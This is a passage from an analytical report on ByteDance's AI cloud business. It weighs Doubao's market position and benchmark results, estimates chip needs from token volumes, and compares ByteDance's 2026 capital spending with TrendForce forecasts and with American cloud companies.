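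In the wider AI cloud market, worth 68.4 billion yuan in 2025, Alibaba had twice ByteDance's share. The pattern is similar in cloud services for carmakers. Alibaba has 45.1% of an 8.34 billion yuan market for computing and storage, and Volcano Engine has 45% of a 710 million yuan market for AI assistants in cars, according to 象先志's *阿里云与火山重分汽车云* (2026). But Volcano Engine is catching up in computing for carmakers, where it rose from outside the top five suppliers in early 2024 to second in the first half of 2026.

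ByteDance's claim to lead China's cloud market depends on video continuing to grow. That is a reasonable bet, since video already brings in a third of model-service revenue, but rivals can copy the strategy. In July the Chinese company MiniMax released a video model at less than a third of the usual price per second, on the same day that ByteDance released its own, Seedance 2.5 (Liu 2026, *Chinese firms including DeepSeek, MiniMax unveil new AI achievements*).

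**Model quality**

When Volcano Engine launched Doubao 2.1 Pro in June, it presented test results that matched or beat those of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. 张's *Token调用量增长超10倍！豆包大模型2.1上线，Seedance 2.5预计7月初正式上线* lists the results, including the top score on GDPval, a set of tasks from 44 occupations, and 59.8 on SciCode, a test of scientific programming.

Independent evidence is less favorable to ByteDance. In late November, Arena, a website where people compare anonymous answers and vote for the better one, ranked Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, as the best Chinese model for text. It was 22nd overall, so every ByteDance text model ranked lower than that. IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026) gives Kimi K3 a score of 1,488, against 1,527 for the leader, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. On the usual formula for such scores, people would prefer the Google model to Kimi K3 only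 about 56% of the time. In the image ranking, ByteDance's Seedream 5.5 was the best Chinese model, in 11th place.

A company can choose tests on which its model does well, and the model may have seen the questions during training. In October, Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent testing firm, moved most of its index to private questions and dropped SciCode and its own version of GDPval. The gap between the best overall model and the best downloadable one then grew from 3 points to 12. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 46 against the leader's 58, and DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 32, according to *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* (杨, 2026). There seems to be no widely reported score for Doubao on the new index, but its June results should probably be discounted too.

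ByteDance added rivals' models to Doubao Work in the autumn. Customers can now choose Kimi, DeepSeek or GLM, a model from the Beijing company Zhipu, according to 每日经济新闻's *豆包工作接入更多模型 并推出限时额度优惠* (2026). This makes sense for a cloud company, which earns something whichever model the customer picks, but a company with clearly the best model would have less reason to do it. Companies choosing an AI cloud told IDC that answer quality mattered most, along with performance and security.

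### From tokens to chips

More chips can't directly make Doubao popular, but ByteDance needs them to serve the people who already use it. A simple formula gives the number:

**chips = tokens per day × computing per token ÷ computing that one chip delivers per day**

ByteDance said Seed 1.6, a Doubao model from June 2025, has 230 billion parameters, of which 23 billion are active for any one token. At two operations per active parameter, each token takes 46 billion operations. At that rate, the 180 trillion tokens processed daily in June 2026 would take about 8.3 trillion trillion operations a day.

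Slow memory keeps Nvidia's H200 well below its peak of 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second. At 20% of that peak, one chip would perform about 34 million trillion operations a day, and ByteDance would need roughly 240,000 chips. At $20,000 each, they would cost $4.8 billion, or 16% of the May budget, excluding servers and buildings.

ByteDance hasn't published the size of its newer models or the share of peak speed that its chips reach, and both make a big difference:

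| Share of peak speed | 10 billion active parameters | 23 billion | 50 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 210,000 chips | 480,000 | 1,050,000 |
| 20% | 105,000 | 240,000 | 530,000 |
| 40% | 53,000 | 120,000 | 260,000 |

The estimate also assumes that people use Doubao evenly around the clock. If the busiest hour has twice the average traffic, ByteDance needs twice as many chips or has to make some users wait. ByteDance also has too few H200s in mainland China to handle most of this traffic. With Huawei's slower Ascend 910C, the central estimate would be about 300,000 chips.

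Growth in usage matters more than any of these details. If usage grew tenfold again by June 2027 and ByteDance found no way to do the work more cheaply, it would need 2.4 million H200s, costing about $48 billion. It will certainly find some savings, but a company whose usage grows that fast can still outgrow a $30 billion budget within a year. This is probably the best business reason for ByteDance to have discussed $70 billion.

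An agent has to reread its instructions, its earlier work and the results of each step before taking the next. In Volcano Engine's own examples, Doubao 2.1 Pro worked for nearly 18 hours to write 1,303 lines of code for a chip design, and one developer had it run more than 500 agents at once to build a 3D city.

However, agents need less computing than their token counts suggest. A server can keep the results of text it has already read, a technique called caching, so reading the same text again takes much less work. Doubao 2.1 Pro costs 6 yuan per million tokens of new input, 1.2 yuan for cached input and 30 yuan for output. Volcano Engine gives an average of 1.96 yuan for programming and agents. If that average uses the list prices, at least 84% of the tokens must be cached input. For this kind of work, the calculation above could overstate the arithmetic several times over, although the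 cached text takes up a lot of expensive memory.

Caching helps less with video, because the model has to create every second of it. Seedance 2.0 cost 46 yuan per million tokens in March, or about 1 yuan per second of video, according to DoNews' *豆包大模型*, so each second takes about 22,000 tokens. A 30-second clip, the longest that Seedance 2.5 can make in one go, would take about 650,000 tokens, as many as 1,300 chatbot answers of 500 tokens each. Each video token can also take more computing than a text token, because most video models start from random noise and go over the whole clip many times to refine it.

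### What ByteDance sells abroad

ByteDance sells cloud services outside China under the name BytePlus. BytePlus offers roughly what Volcano Engine offers in China, including computing, recommendation software and access to ByteDance's models. Its natural customers are app makers, online shops and media companies that want the technology behind TikTok, especially in Southeast Asia, where Chinese ownership is less of a problem than in the United States.

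Its consumer products are much bigger, led by TikTok and then the video editor CapCut. ByteDance also has a chatbot for foreign users called Dola, formerly Cici, and a programming tool called Trae. More than 30% of its revenue came from abroad in the first half of 2026, up from about 25% in 2024, according to 凤凰网科技's *因加大AI投入，字节跳动2026上半年净利润下降* (2026). TikTok Shop, its online shopping service, had 400 million active customers in 2025 and sold nearly $100 billion of goods. ByteDance already challenges the top American companies in advertising and shopping.

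ByteDance is far behind Amazon and Microsoft in cloud computing. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, had revenue of about $129 billion in 2025, and Microsoft's Azure passed $75 billion in the fiscal year that ended in June 2025. ByteDance doesn't publish BytePlus's revenue. Its share of the Chinese AI cloud market in 2025 comes to about 10 billion yuan, or $1.4 billion, so AWS's total revenue was about 90 times as large.

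The American companies also have far more locations. At the start of 2026, AWS had nearly 40 regions and Azure had more than 70. Customers can choose which region, or group of data centres, holds their data, and many banks and governments must keep theirs in their own country. TrendForce counted ByteDance operations in only eight countries, and many of its data centres there serve TikTok rather than outside customers.

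DoNews reported in March that Doubao was still used mainly in China, though its use abroad was growing fast. TikTok needs servers near its users whether or not BytePlus wins a large customer, so ByteDance's heavy capital spending abroad isn't good evidence that it is trying to take business from AWS.

### Obstacles abroad

The hardest obstacle is ownership. China's intelligence law requires companies to help the state's intelligence services, so a foreign bank has to ask whether the Chinese government could demand its data from BytePlus. ByteDance runs much of its foreign business from Singapore and says it keeps foreign users' data outside China. This reduces the practical risk, but a parent company in Beijing can still give orders to its subsidiaries, so some customers will refuse at any price.

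Data rules add to the cost. In May 2025 Ireland's data regulator fined TikTok €530 million over transfers of European users' data to China. TikTok's response is to keep that data in its European data centres and let an outside security company check who has access. Storing the data in Europe is a large part of why TikTok is spending €12 billion there. A business customer could benefit from the same arrangement, but would have to trust a company that regulators have already found breaking the rules.

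In January 2026 ByteDance completed a deal in which it had to give up control of TikTok's American app. The app moved into a joint venture with mostly non-Chinese owners, including the software company Oracle. ByteDance kept just under 20% of the venture, along with TikTok's American advertising and shopping businesses, and has since been expanding TikTok Shop in the United States. The deal was decent for ByteDance's revenue, but it makes TikTok harder to use for promoting a chatbot to Americans, because the venture controls the data and the recommendation software.

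Limits on chips affect BytePlus more than TikTok because customers who rent AI computing usually want Nvidia's best chips, which AWS and Microsoft can offer almost anywhere. In response, ByteDance has rented those chips and ordered slower custom ones, but the US rule of November 2026 on remote access threatens its access to the rented chips.

Video is ByteDance's strongest AI product, but in February 2026 Disney accused the company of using Disney characters in its video model, Seedance 2.0, without permission. The model had still not gone on sale abroad in late March. ByteDance promised stronger safeguards. These may satisfy the studios, but they also make the model less useful to people who liked it because it could generate those characters.

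Despite these obstacles, ByteDance has a realistic chance of winning consumers, as well as businesses in Southeast Asia, the Middle East and Latin America that care mostly about price. It looks unlikely to seriously challenge Microsoft or Amazon for the business of large American and European companies within the life of the servers it buys in 2026.

### Whether the spending will pay

ByteDance's AI business had annualised revenue of about $4 billion in July 2026, according to 财新网's *字节跳动调整AI业务架构 大模型业务ARR为40亿美元* (2026). An annualised figure scales up revenue from a recent period, often a month, to a full year, so ByteDance had not yet earned $4 billion in any actual year. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *ByteDance tops China’s AI revenue at $4bn, folds Lark into Doubao* that this was still the largest figure any Chinese company had claimed.

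AI revenue is small relative to the spending. If the equipment lasts five years, revenue would have to reach 1.5 times its July level just to cover the $6 billion of yearly depreciation on the May budget, and 3.5 times that level to cover the $14 billion a year at the $70 billion ceiling.

Chinese customers also pay little. EconoTimes' *ByteDance Leads Six Chinese AI Firms in $11 Billion Annual Revenue Estimate* (2026) puts the combined revenue of six Chinese AI companies at about a tenth of the $105 billion that OpenAI and Anthropic earn together. Volcano Engine says Doubao 2.1 Pro costs nearly 80% less than Anthropic's top models. In November, ByteDance temporarily cut usage charges in Doubao Work and gave new users 30 days free.

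ByteDance also serves users who pay nothing, and each extra question they ask uses computing power but brings in almost no revenue. More than 200 million people use the Doubao app every day, but in the first half of the year it earned less than 1 million yuan a day, mostly from shopping commissions, according to the Chinese outlet LatePost, as cited in 凤凰网科技's *豆包大模型的日均tokens调用量达到180万亿* (2026). That is about half a fen per user a day, or less than a tenth of a US cent.

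Open models make it harder for ByteDance to raise prices. Anyone with enough servers can run a downloadable model and sell access to it. EconoTimes reports that on one day in September, companies other than Zhipu handled about 75% of the use of Zhipu's GLM-5 on OpenRouter, a marketplace for models. A customer who finds ByteDance's Doubao too expensive can switch to a similar model within days.

On the other side of the argument, revenue from model services in China rose 889% in a year while the number of tokens rose 432%, according to 金融界's *中国MaaS市场2026年上半年规模106.3亿元，同比增长889.4%* (2026). Revenue per million tokens therefore rose from about 2 yuan to 3.7, during what is widely called a price war. List prices may well have fallen for the same quality, but customers moved to better models and to video, which cost more. This is the best evidence that ByteDance can earn more from each chip as well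 as buy more chips.

Business sales are growing too. ByteDance said in November that Doubao Work, a three-month-old product, had more than 8 million daily users and more than 2 billion yuan of annualised revenue from companies (吕, 2026, *豆包工作日活突破800万，企业客户ARR突破20亿元*). Some of that revenue may come from older contracts for Lark, its office software, which ByteDance split between the Doubao and Volcano Engine teams in July. ByteDance's chief executive, Liang Rubo, said in September that the company would put more resources into the business market (Yicai Global, 2026, *China’s ByteDance to Invest More in Enterprise Market as AI Agents Mature*).

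A company that is short of computing power can also lose customers. Moonshot AI restricted some of its consumer services in the summer to save capacity for paying users, even though its Kimi K3 had just attracted a lot of attention. ByteDance is much less likely to have to do this if it buys enough chips, and users who leave a rival because of a waiting list may move to Doubao and stay.

ByteDance could earn the money back through its existing businesses rather than from AI products. Its total revenue is running at about $240 billion a year, mostly from advertising and shopping. If better recommendations raised that by 2.5%, they would bring in $6 billion a year, as much as the yearly cost of equipment under the May budget. The rise would have to be somewhat larger to cover that cost, because some of the extra revenue would go on other expenses. Doubao may also pay for itself by keeping people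 from searching and shopping in Alibaba's apps, though nobody outside the company can measure that.

The May budget will therefore probably pay off, even if most Doubao users never pay for the service. Spending the full $70 billion would be much riskier. It would pay off only with nearly 6% more revenue from the existing business, or several years of rapid growth in AI sales at decent prices. Much of the additional money would also have to be spent abroad, where ByteDance has the fewest AI customers.

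## ByteDance beside the world's largest cloud spenders

*Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts capital spending from July to September at $34.9 billion for Meta and $78.7 billion for Amazon. Meta's spending in that quarter alone exceeds ByteDance's May budget for all of 2026, and Amazon's exceeds even the $70 billion ceiling.

TrendForce combines ByteDance with eight other large spenders in one total. Its public forecasts give no separate figure for ByteDance, though its paid reports may contain one. The totals limit how much spending TrendForce can have assumed for ByteDance.

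### TrendForce's forecasts for 2026

On 6 May 2026, TrendForce estimated that Google, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle, ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu would together spend about $830 billion in 2026, 79% more than in 2025. It put Microsoft at $190 billion, Google at $180–190 billion, Meta at $125–145 billion and Amazon's cloud business, AWS, at more than $230 billion.

This was one of a series of increases. TrendForce's forecast for 2026 started at more than $520 billion in *CSP CapEx to Soar Past US$520 Billion in 2026* (2025), passed $600 billion a month later in *CSP CapEx Expected to Exceed US$600 Billion in 2026* (2025), and passed $710 billion in *Combined CapEx of Top Eight CSPs to Exceed $710 Billion in 2026* (2026). Those three forecasts left out ByteDance. The last two rows of the table come from TrendForce's *AI Server Shipments Forecast Raised to Nearly 31% YoY in 2026*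 (2026) and from 金融界.

| Date of forecast | Companies | Total for 2026 | Growth over 2025 | Implied total for 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 October 2025 | eight | more than $520 billion | about 24% | about $420 billion |
| 6 November 2025 | eight | more than $600 billion | 40% | about $429 billion |
| 25 February 2026 | eight | more than $710 billion | 61% | about $441 billion |
| 6 May 2026 | nine | about $830 billion | 79% | about $464 billion |
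| 3 August 2026 | nine | more than $886.7 billion | about 90% | about $467 billion |
| 14 October 2026 | nine | more than $957 billion | 106% | about $465 billion |

Each figure in the last column is the total divided by one plus the growth rate, except in the first row, where TrendForce gave both totals and the growth rate is calculated from them. TrendForce's forecast for 2027 also rose, from about $1.3 trillion in August to $1.531 trillion in October, according to 东方财富网's *TrendForce：九大云服务供应商 2027 年资本支出总额有望突破 1.5 万亿美元* (2026). Higher prices and advance payments explain part of these increases.

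In May TrendForce said it had raised its forecast growth rate for 2026 "from 61% to 79%". The 61% matches its February forecast, which covered eight companies, while the 79% covers those eight and ByteDance. Adding ByteDance makes little difference to the growth rate. If it accounted for $23–30 billion of the May total, the other eight would spend $800–807 billion, 81–83% more than in 2025. The addition matters more in dollars, because it would account for $23–30 billion of the $120 billion increase since February.

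The growth rate for Microsoft has a bigger problem. TrendForce expected the company's spending to grow by about 130%, which implies that it spent $83 billion in 2025. That matches Microsoft's cash payments for property and equipment in the calendar year, but the $190 billion for 2026 includes finance leases. With leases included, Microsoft's 2025 capex was about $118 billion, so its like-for-like growth is about 60%. Adding the missing $35 billion to the 2025 total would cut the nine companies' growth from 79% to about 66%.

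### What the totals imply about ByteDance

The implied totals for 2025 differ by about $23 billion between February and May:

**830 ÷ 1.79 − 710 ÷ 1.61 ≈ 464 − 441 = 23**

This difference is close to the $21.5–25 billion that ByteDance reportedly spent in 2025, so TrendForce probably used a similar figure. But the estimate is rough. If TrendForce rounded the growth rates to the nearest point and the totals to the nearest $10 billion, the difference could be from about $14 billion to $31 billion. TrendForce may also have corrected the other companies' 2025 figures in the meantime.

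The same method doesn't work as well for 2026, because the American companies gave ranges. TrendForce's figures for Microsoft, Google, Meta and AWS add up to $725–755 billion, which leaves $75–105 billion for Oracle and the four Chinese companies. In December 2025 Oracle forecast capex of about $50 billion for its fiscal year ending in May 2026. If it spent the same in calendar 2026, the four Chinese companies would spend a combined $25–55 billion.

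TrendForce's total is too small to include $70 billion for ByteDance, and even the $30 billion budget reported in May would leave little for Alibaba and Tencent. TrendForce published its estimate three days before the South China Morning Post reported that budget and three weeks before Bloomberg reported the plan of up to $70 billion, so it most likely had only the December plan of about $23 billion to work with. Its total is therefore not evidence against the higher figures.

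TrendForce's August forecast is more useful because it came late enough to take both reports into account. It put the five American companies' share at "nearly 90%" of the $886.7 billion total. That leaves about $89 billion for the Chinese companies if the American share is 90%, or about $98 billion if it is 89%. TrendForce also expected the Chinese companies' spending to grow by more than 80%, with ByteDance posting the largest increase.

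Those statements make it unlikely that TrendForce's figure for ByteDance is either $30 billion or $70 billion. Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu together spent about $30 billion in 2025, judging by their own figures. If ByteDance spent $70 billion, only $19–28 billion would be left for the other three in 2026, so they would have to cut their spending during an AI boom, even though Tencent had promised to invest more.

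If ByteDance spent $30 billion, the other three would have to roughly double their combined spending, to $59–68 billion, so ByteDance's increase of 20–40% over 2025 would not be the largest of the four. For its percentage increase to be the largest, ByteDance would have to spend more than $39–45 billion. If TrendForce meant the largest increase in dollars, the minimum would be about $31–35 billion.

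TrendForce therefore probably expected ByteDance to spend around $40–50 billion. With ByteDance in that range, the other three companies could still raise their spending by between 30% and 90%. This doesn't confirm that ByteDance had raised its budget, because TrendForce's analysts had presumably read the same news reports and may simply have chosen a number between the two reported figures. But they also know a good deal about server and chip orders, so their guess is more reliable than most.

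TrendForce's October total of $957 billion is harder to interpret. At the end of that month, the four largest American spenders expected to spend $720–740 billion in 2026, according to Fitzgerald. That leaves $217–237 billion for Oracle and the four Chinese companies, far more than in May or August. The remainder could easily include $70 billion for ByteDance, but TrendForce doesn't appear to have published how it divided the total. It could equally have expected the American companies to exceed their own forecasts, as Meta did in 2025.

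### Share and rank

ByteDance's share of TrendForce's May total is 3.6% if it spends $30 billion and 8.4% if it spends $70 billion. Its shares of the October total are 3.1% and 7.3%, respectively.

丁 wrote that ByteDance's AI investment was approaching the level of the global giants, and compared it with a combined $725 billion for Google's parent Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. That averages about $181 billion per company. ByteDance would spend 39% of that average at $70 billion, and 17% under the May budget of $30 billion. "Approaching" is a generous description even of the $70 billion ceiling, although ByteDance would be much closer than any Chinese company was in 2025.

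The table uses the latest figure available for each company. The American figures other than Oracle's are forecasts from October 2026. Alibaba's and Tencent's figures are older, so they probably understate the two companies' 2026 spending.

| Company | Capital spending | Period | Multiple of $30 billion | Multiple of $70 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | about $220 billion | 2026, forecast | 7.3 | 3.1 |
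| Google | $195–205 billion | 2026, forecast | 6.7 | 2.9 |
| Microsoft | about $170 billion | 2026, forecast | 5.7 | 2.4 |
| Meta | $135–145 billion | 2026, forecast | 4.7 | 2.0 |
| Oracle | about $50 billion | year to May 2026, forecast | 1.7 | 0.7 |
| Alibaba | about $17 billion (120 billion yuan), AI and cloud only | year to September 2025 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Tencent | about $11 billion (79 billion yuan) | 2025 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

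ByteDance would probably rank sixth among TrendForce's nine companies, behind Oracle, if it spent the $30 billion budgeted in May. At $70 billion, it would probably rank fifth, spending half as much as Meta. Baidu is last in either case, with capital spending of probably less than $3 billion a year.

At $30 billion, ByteDance is not quite certain to rank first among the Chinese companies. Alibaba would pass ByteDance if it raised its spending about 75% from the level in the table, and TrendForce expects the four Chinese companies' combined spending to grow by more than that. At $70 billion, ByteDance would be well ahead.

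**Amazon**

Amazon's $220 billion forecast also covers warehouses and delivery. AWS accounted for $51.1 billion of the company's $78.7 billion in spending in the third quarter, or about two-thirds. At that share, AWS would spend around $143 billion in 2026, about as much as Meta. TrendForce's May figure of more than $230 billion "for AWS" is higher than Amazon's forecast for the whole company, so it was probably a company-wide estimate mislabeled as AWS's.

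**Microsoft**

Microsoft (2026) told investors in April that it expected to spend about $190 billion in calendar 2026. This forecast can be compared with ByteDance's because it covers the calendar year, not Microsoft's fiscal year, which ends in June. In July Microsoft lowered the figure to $175 billion without changing its investment plans. It had raised the expected life of its data centres and offices from 15 years to 25, which turns many future finance leases into operating leases, and those don't count as capex.

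An accounting choice took that $15 billion, equal to half of ByteDance's May budget, out of Microsoft's capex without the company giving up any servers. A similar choice at ByteDance could change its total by billions of dollars. Microsoft's later cut to $170 billion reflected a real delay, because other companies were late in delivering data centre capacity.

Microsoft's capital spending can be counted in two ways even for a single quarter. AlphaSense's *Microsoft Corp Earnings* puts capex for July to September 2026 at $45.2 billion, including $7.4 billion of finance leases, and cash payments at $39.4 billion. The $5.8 billion difference is smaller than the leases because Microsoft doesn't always pay for equipment in the quarter it arrives.

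**Spending and revenue**

The American companies also spend a larger share of their revenue. Microsoft's capex that quarter was about 49% of its $92.3 billion in revenue, and Alphabet's was 40% of its $127.6 billion, based on revenue figures in 罗 (2026), *Alphabet盘后跌超9% ，三季度营收利润不及预期，云收入同比增长103%*. ByteDance, with annual revenue of about $240 billion, would spend 12.5% of it under the May budget and 29% at the ceiling. The May budget is therefore closer to Tencent's cautious spending in 2025 than to Microsoft's or Alphabet's spending in 2026.

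This pace strains the American companies' finances. Fitzgerald calculated that the combined free cash flow (the cash left after capex) of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft had fallen 70% in a year, to $62.4 billion over the latest four quarters. In the third quarter it was negative at all but Microsoft. ByteDance could double its May budget and still spend a smaller share of its revenue than they do.

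The other companies are also increasing their spending. If ByteDance spent the possible $100 billion in 2027, that would be 6.5% of TrendForce's total for the year, a smaller share than $70 billion would be in 2026. To match the share it would have under the May budget, ByteDance would have to spend about $48 billion in 2027.

### Why equal dollars don't buy equal computing

ByteDance gets less computing than American companies for each dollar it spends on AI chips. At $20,000, Nvidia's H200 provides about 0.79 points per dollar of total processing performance (TPP), the US measure of a chip's peak arithmetic. American companies can freely buy Nvidia's B200, a Blackwell chip. Jensen Huang said in 2024 that Blackwell chips would cost $30,000–40,000, and at $35,000 the B200 provides about 1.03 points per dollar, or 30% more than the H200.

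Chinese chips would have to be a lot cheaper to match that. Huawei's Ascend 910C has a TPP of about 12,800, so it would have to cost about $16,000 to equal the H200 on this measure and $12,400 to equal the B200. TPP measures peak speed, and slower memory and less mature software widen the gap in practice, especially for training.

The American companies also save money with their own chips. TrendForce expected nearly 78% of the AI servers shipped to Google in 2026 to run on its in-house chips, called TPUs. It expected GPUs to account for nearly 60% at AWS, leaving about 40% for Amazon's own chips. Microsoft said in April that its Maia 200 chip delivers over 30% more tokens per dollar than the newest of the other chips it uses. Meta depends more on Nvidia and AMD, whose chips were expected to power over 80% of its new AI servers. ByteDance is trying to save money the same way, but has to design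 its custom chips around the US limits.

ChinaTalk estimates that a data centre costs about $4 billion less per gigawatt to build in China than in the United States. If the total US cost is $35 billion per gigawatt, as Bernstein estimated, a one-gigawatt data centre would cost $31 billion in China, and ByteDance could build about 13% more capacity there for the same money. This saving doesn't apply to data centres in Finland or Norway.

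Leasing also favours ByteDance in this comparison, because other companies pay for most of its buildings. Google spent about 65% of its technical infrastructure budget on servers and networking in the third quarter, and 35% on data centres. If ByteDance spent its entire $30 billion on equipment, it would buy as much as Google does with $46 billion. At $70 billion, the equivalent would be $108 billion.

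That is an upper limit, since ByteDance builds some data centres itself. The American companies lease too. At the end of September, Google had $152 billion of obligations for leases that had not yet started and similar items. Meta is paying for only 20% of two data centre projects in Louisiana and Texas, which are expected to cost $41 billion, and will rent them from 2028 and 2029.

Electricity has a smaller effect, because it is a running cost of only about $1.3 billion a year per gigawatt, by Bernstein's estimate. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that some Chinese local governments had cut electricity bills by up to half for data centres using Chinese chips. Over five years, such a cut could save up to $3.3 billion per gigawatt, about 9% of Bernstein's construction and equipment cost. Chinese chips need more power for the same work, which would offset part of the saving.

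Meta is a useful comparison because, like ByteDance, it buys computing mostly for its own apps. The midpoint of Meta's spending forecast is $140 billion, 4.7 times ByteDance's $30 billion May budget. If Meta spends 39% of that on AI chips, the share in Bernstein's breakdown, its chip spending would be about $55 billion. ByteDance would spend about $16 billion on chips if it kept the 53% share from its December plan. Meta's chip spending would then be only 3.4 times ByteDance's.

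Better chips cancel out most of this. If Meta bought B200s at $35,000 and ByteDance bought only H200s at $20,000, Meta would get about 4.5 times as much peak computing. If ByteDance had to pay $20,000 for each Ascend 910C instead, Meta would get 5.5 times as much. Both figures are close to the original ratio of 4.7, so capex is a fair guide to peak computing in this example. It is a worse guide to training, where ByteDance's mix of slower chips loses more of its peak speed. Capex also leaves out the computing ByteDance gets from Nvidia chips it rents abroad.

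Amazon and Microsoft rent out much of the computing they buy, including to AI companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, while ByteDance uses most of its computing for Douyin, TikTok and Doubao. The gap between ByteDance and the other two is therefore smaller in computing for their own products than in capital spending, although Amazon and Microsoft also earn far more from renting computing out than ByteDance does.

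A single year's spending also leaves out what a company already owns. By Fitzgerald's count, the four largest American spenders have put more than $2 trillion into capex since they were founded. Microsoft added about one gigawatt of capacity in the first three months of 2026 and expected to double its total in two years. SemiAnalysis estimates that ByteDance occupied nearly five gigawatts across China in September. At its first-quarter pace, Microsoft would add that much in about 15 months.
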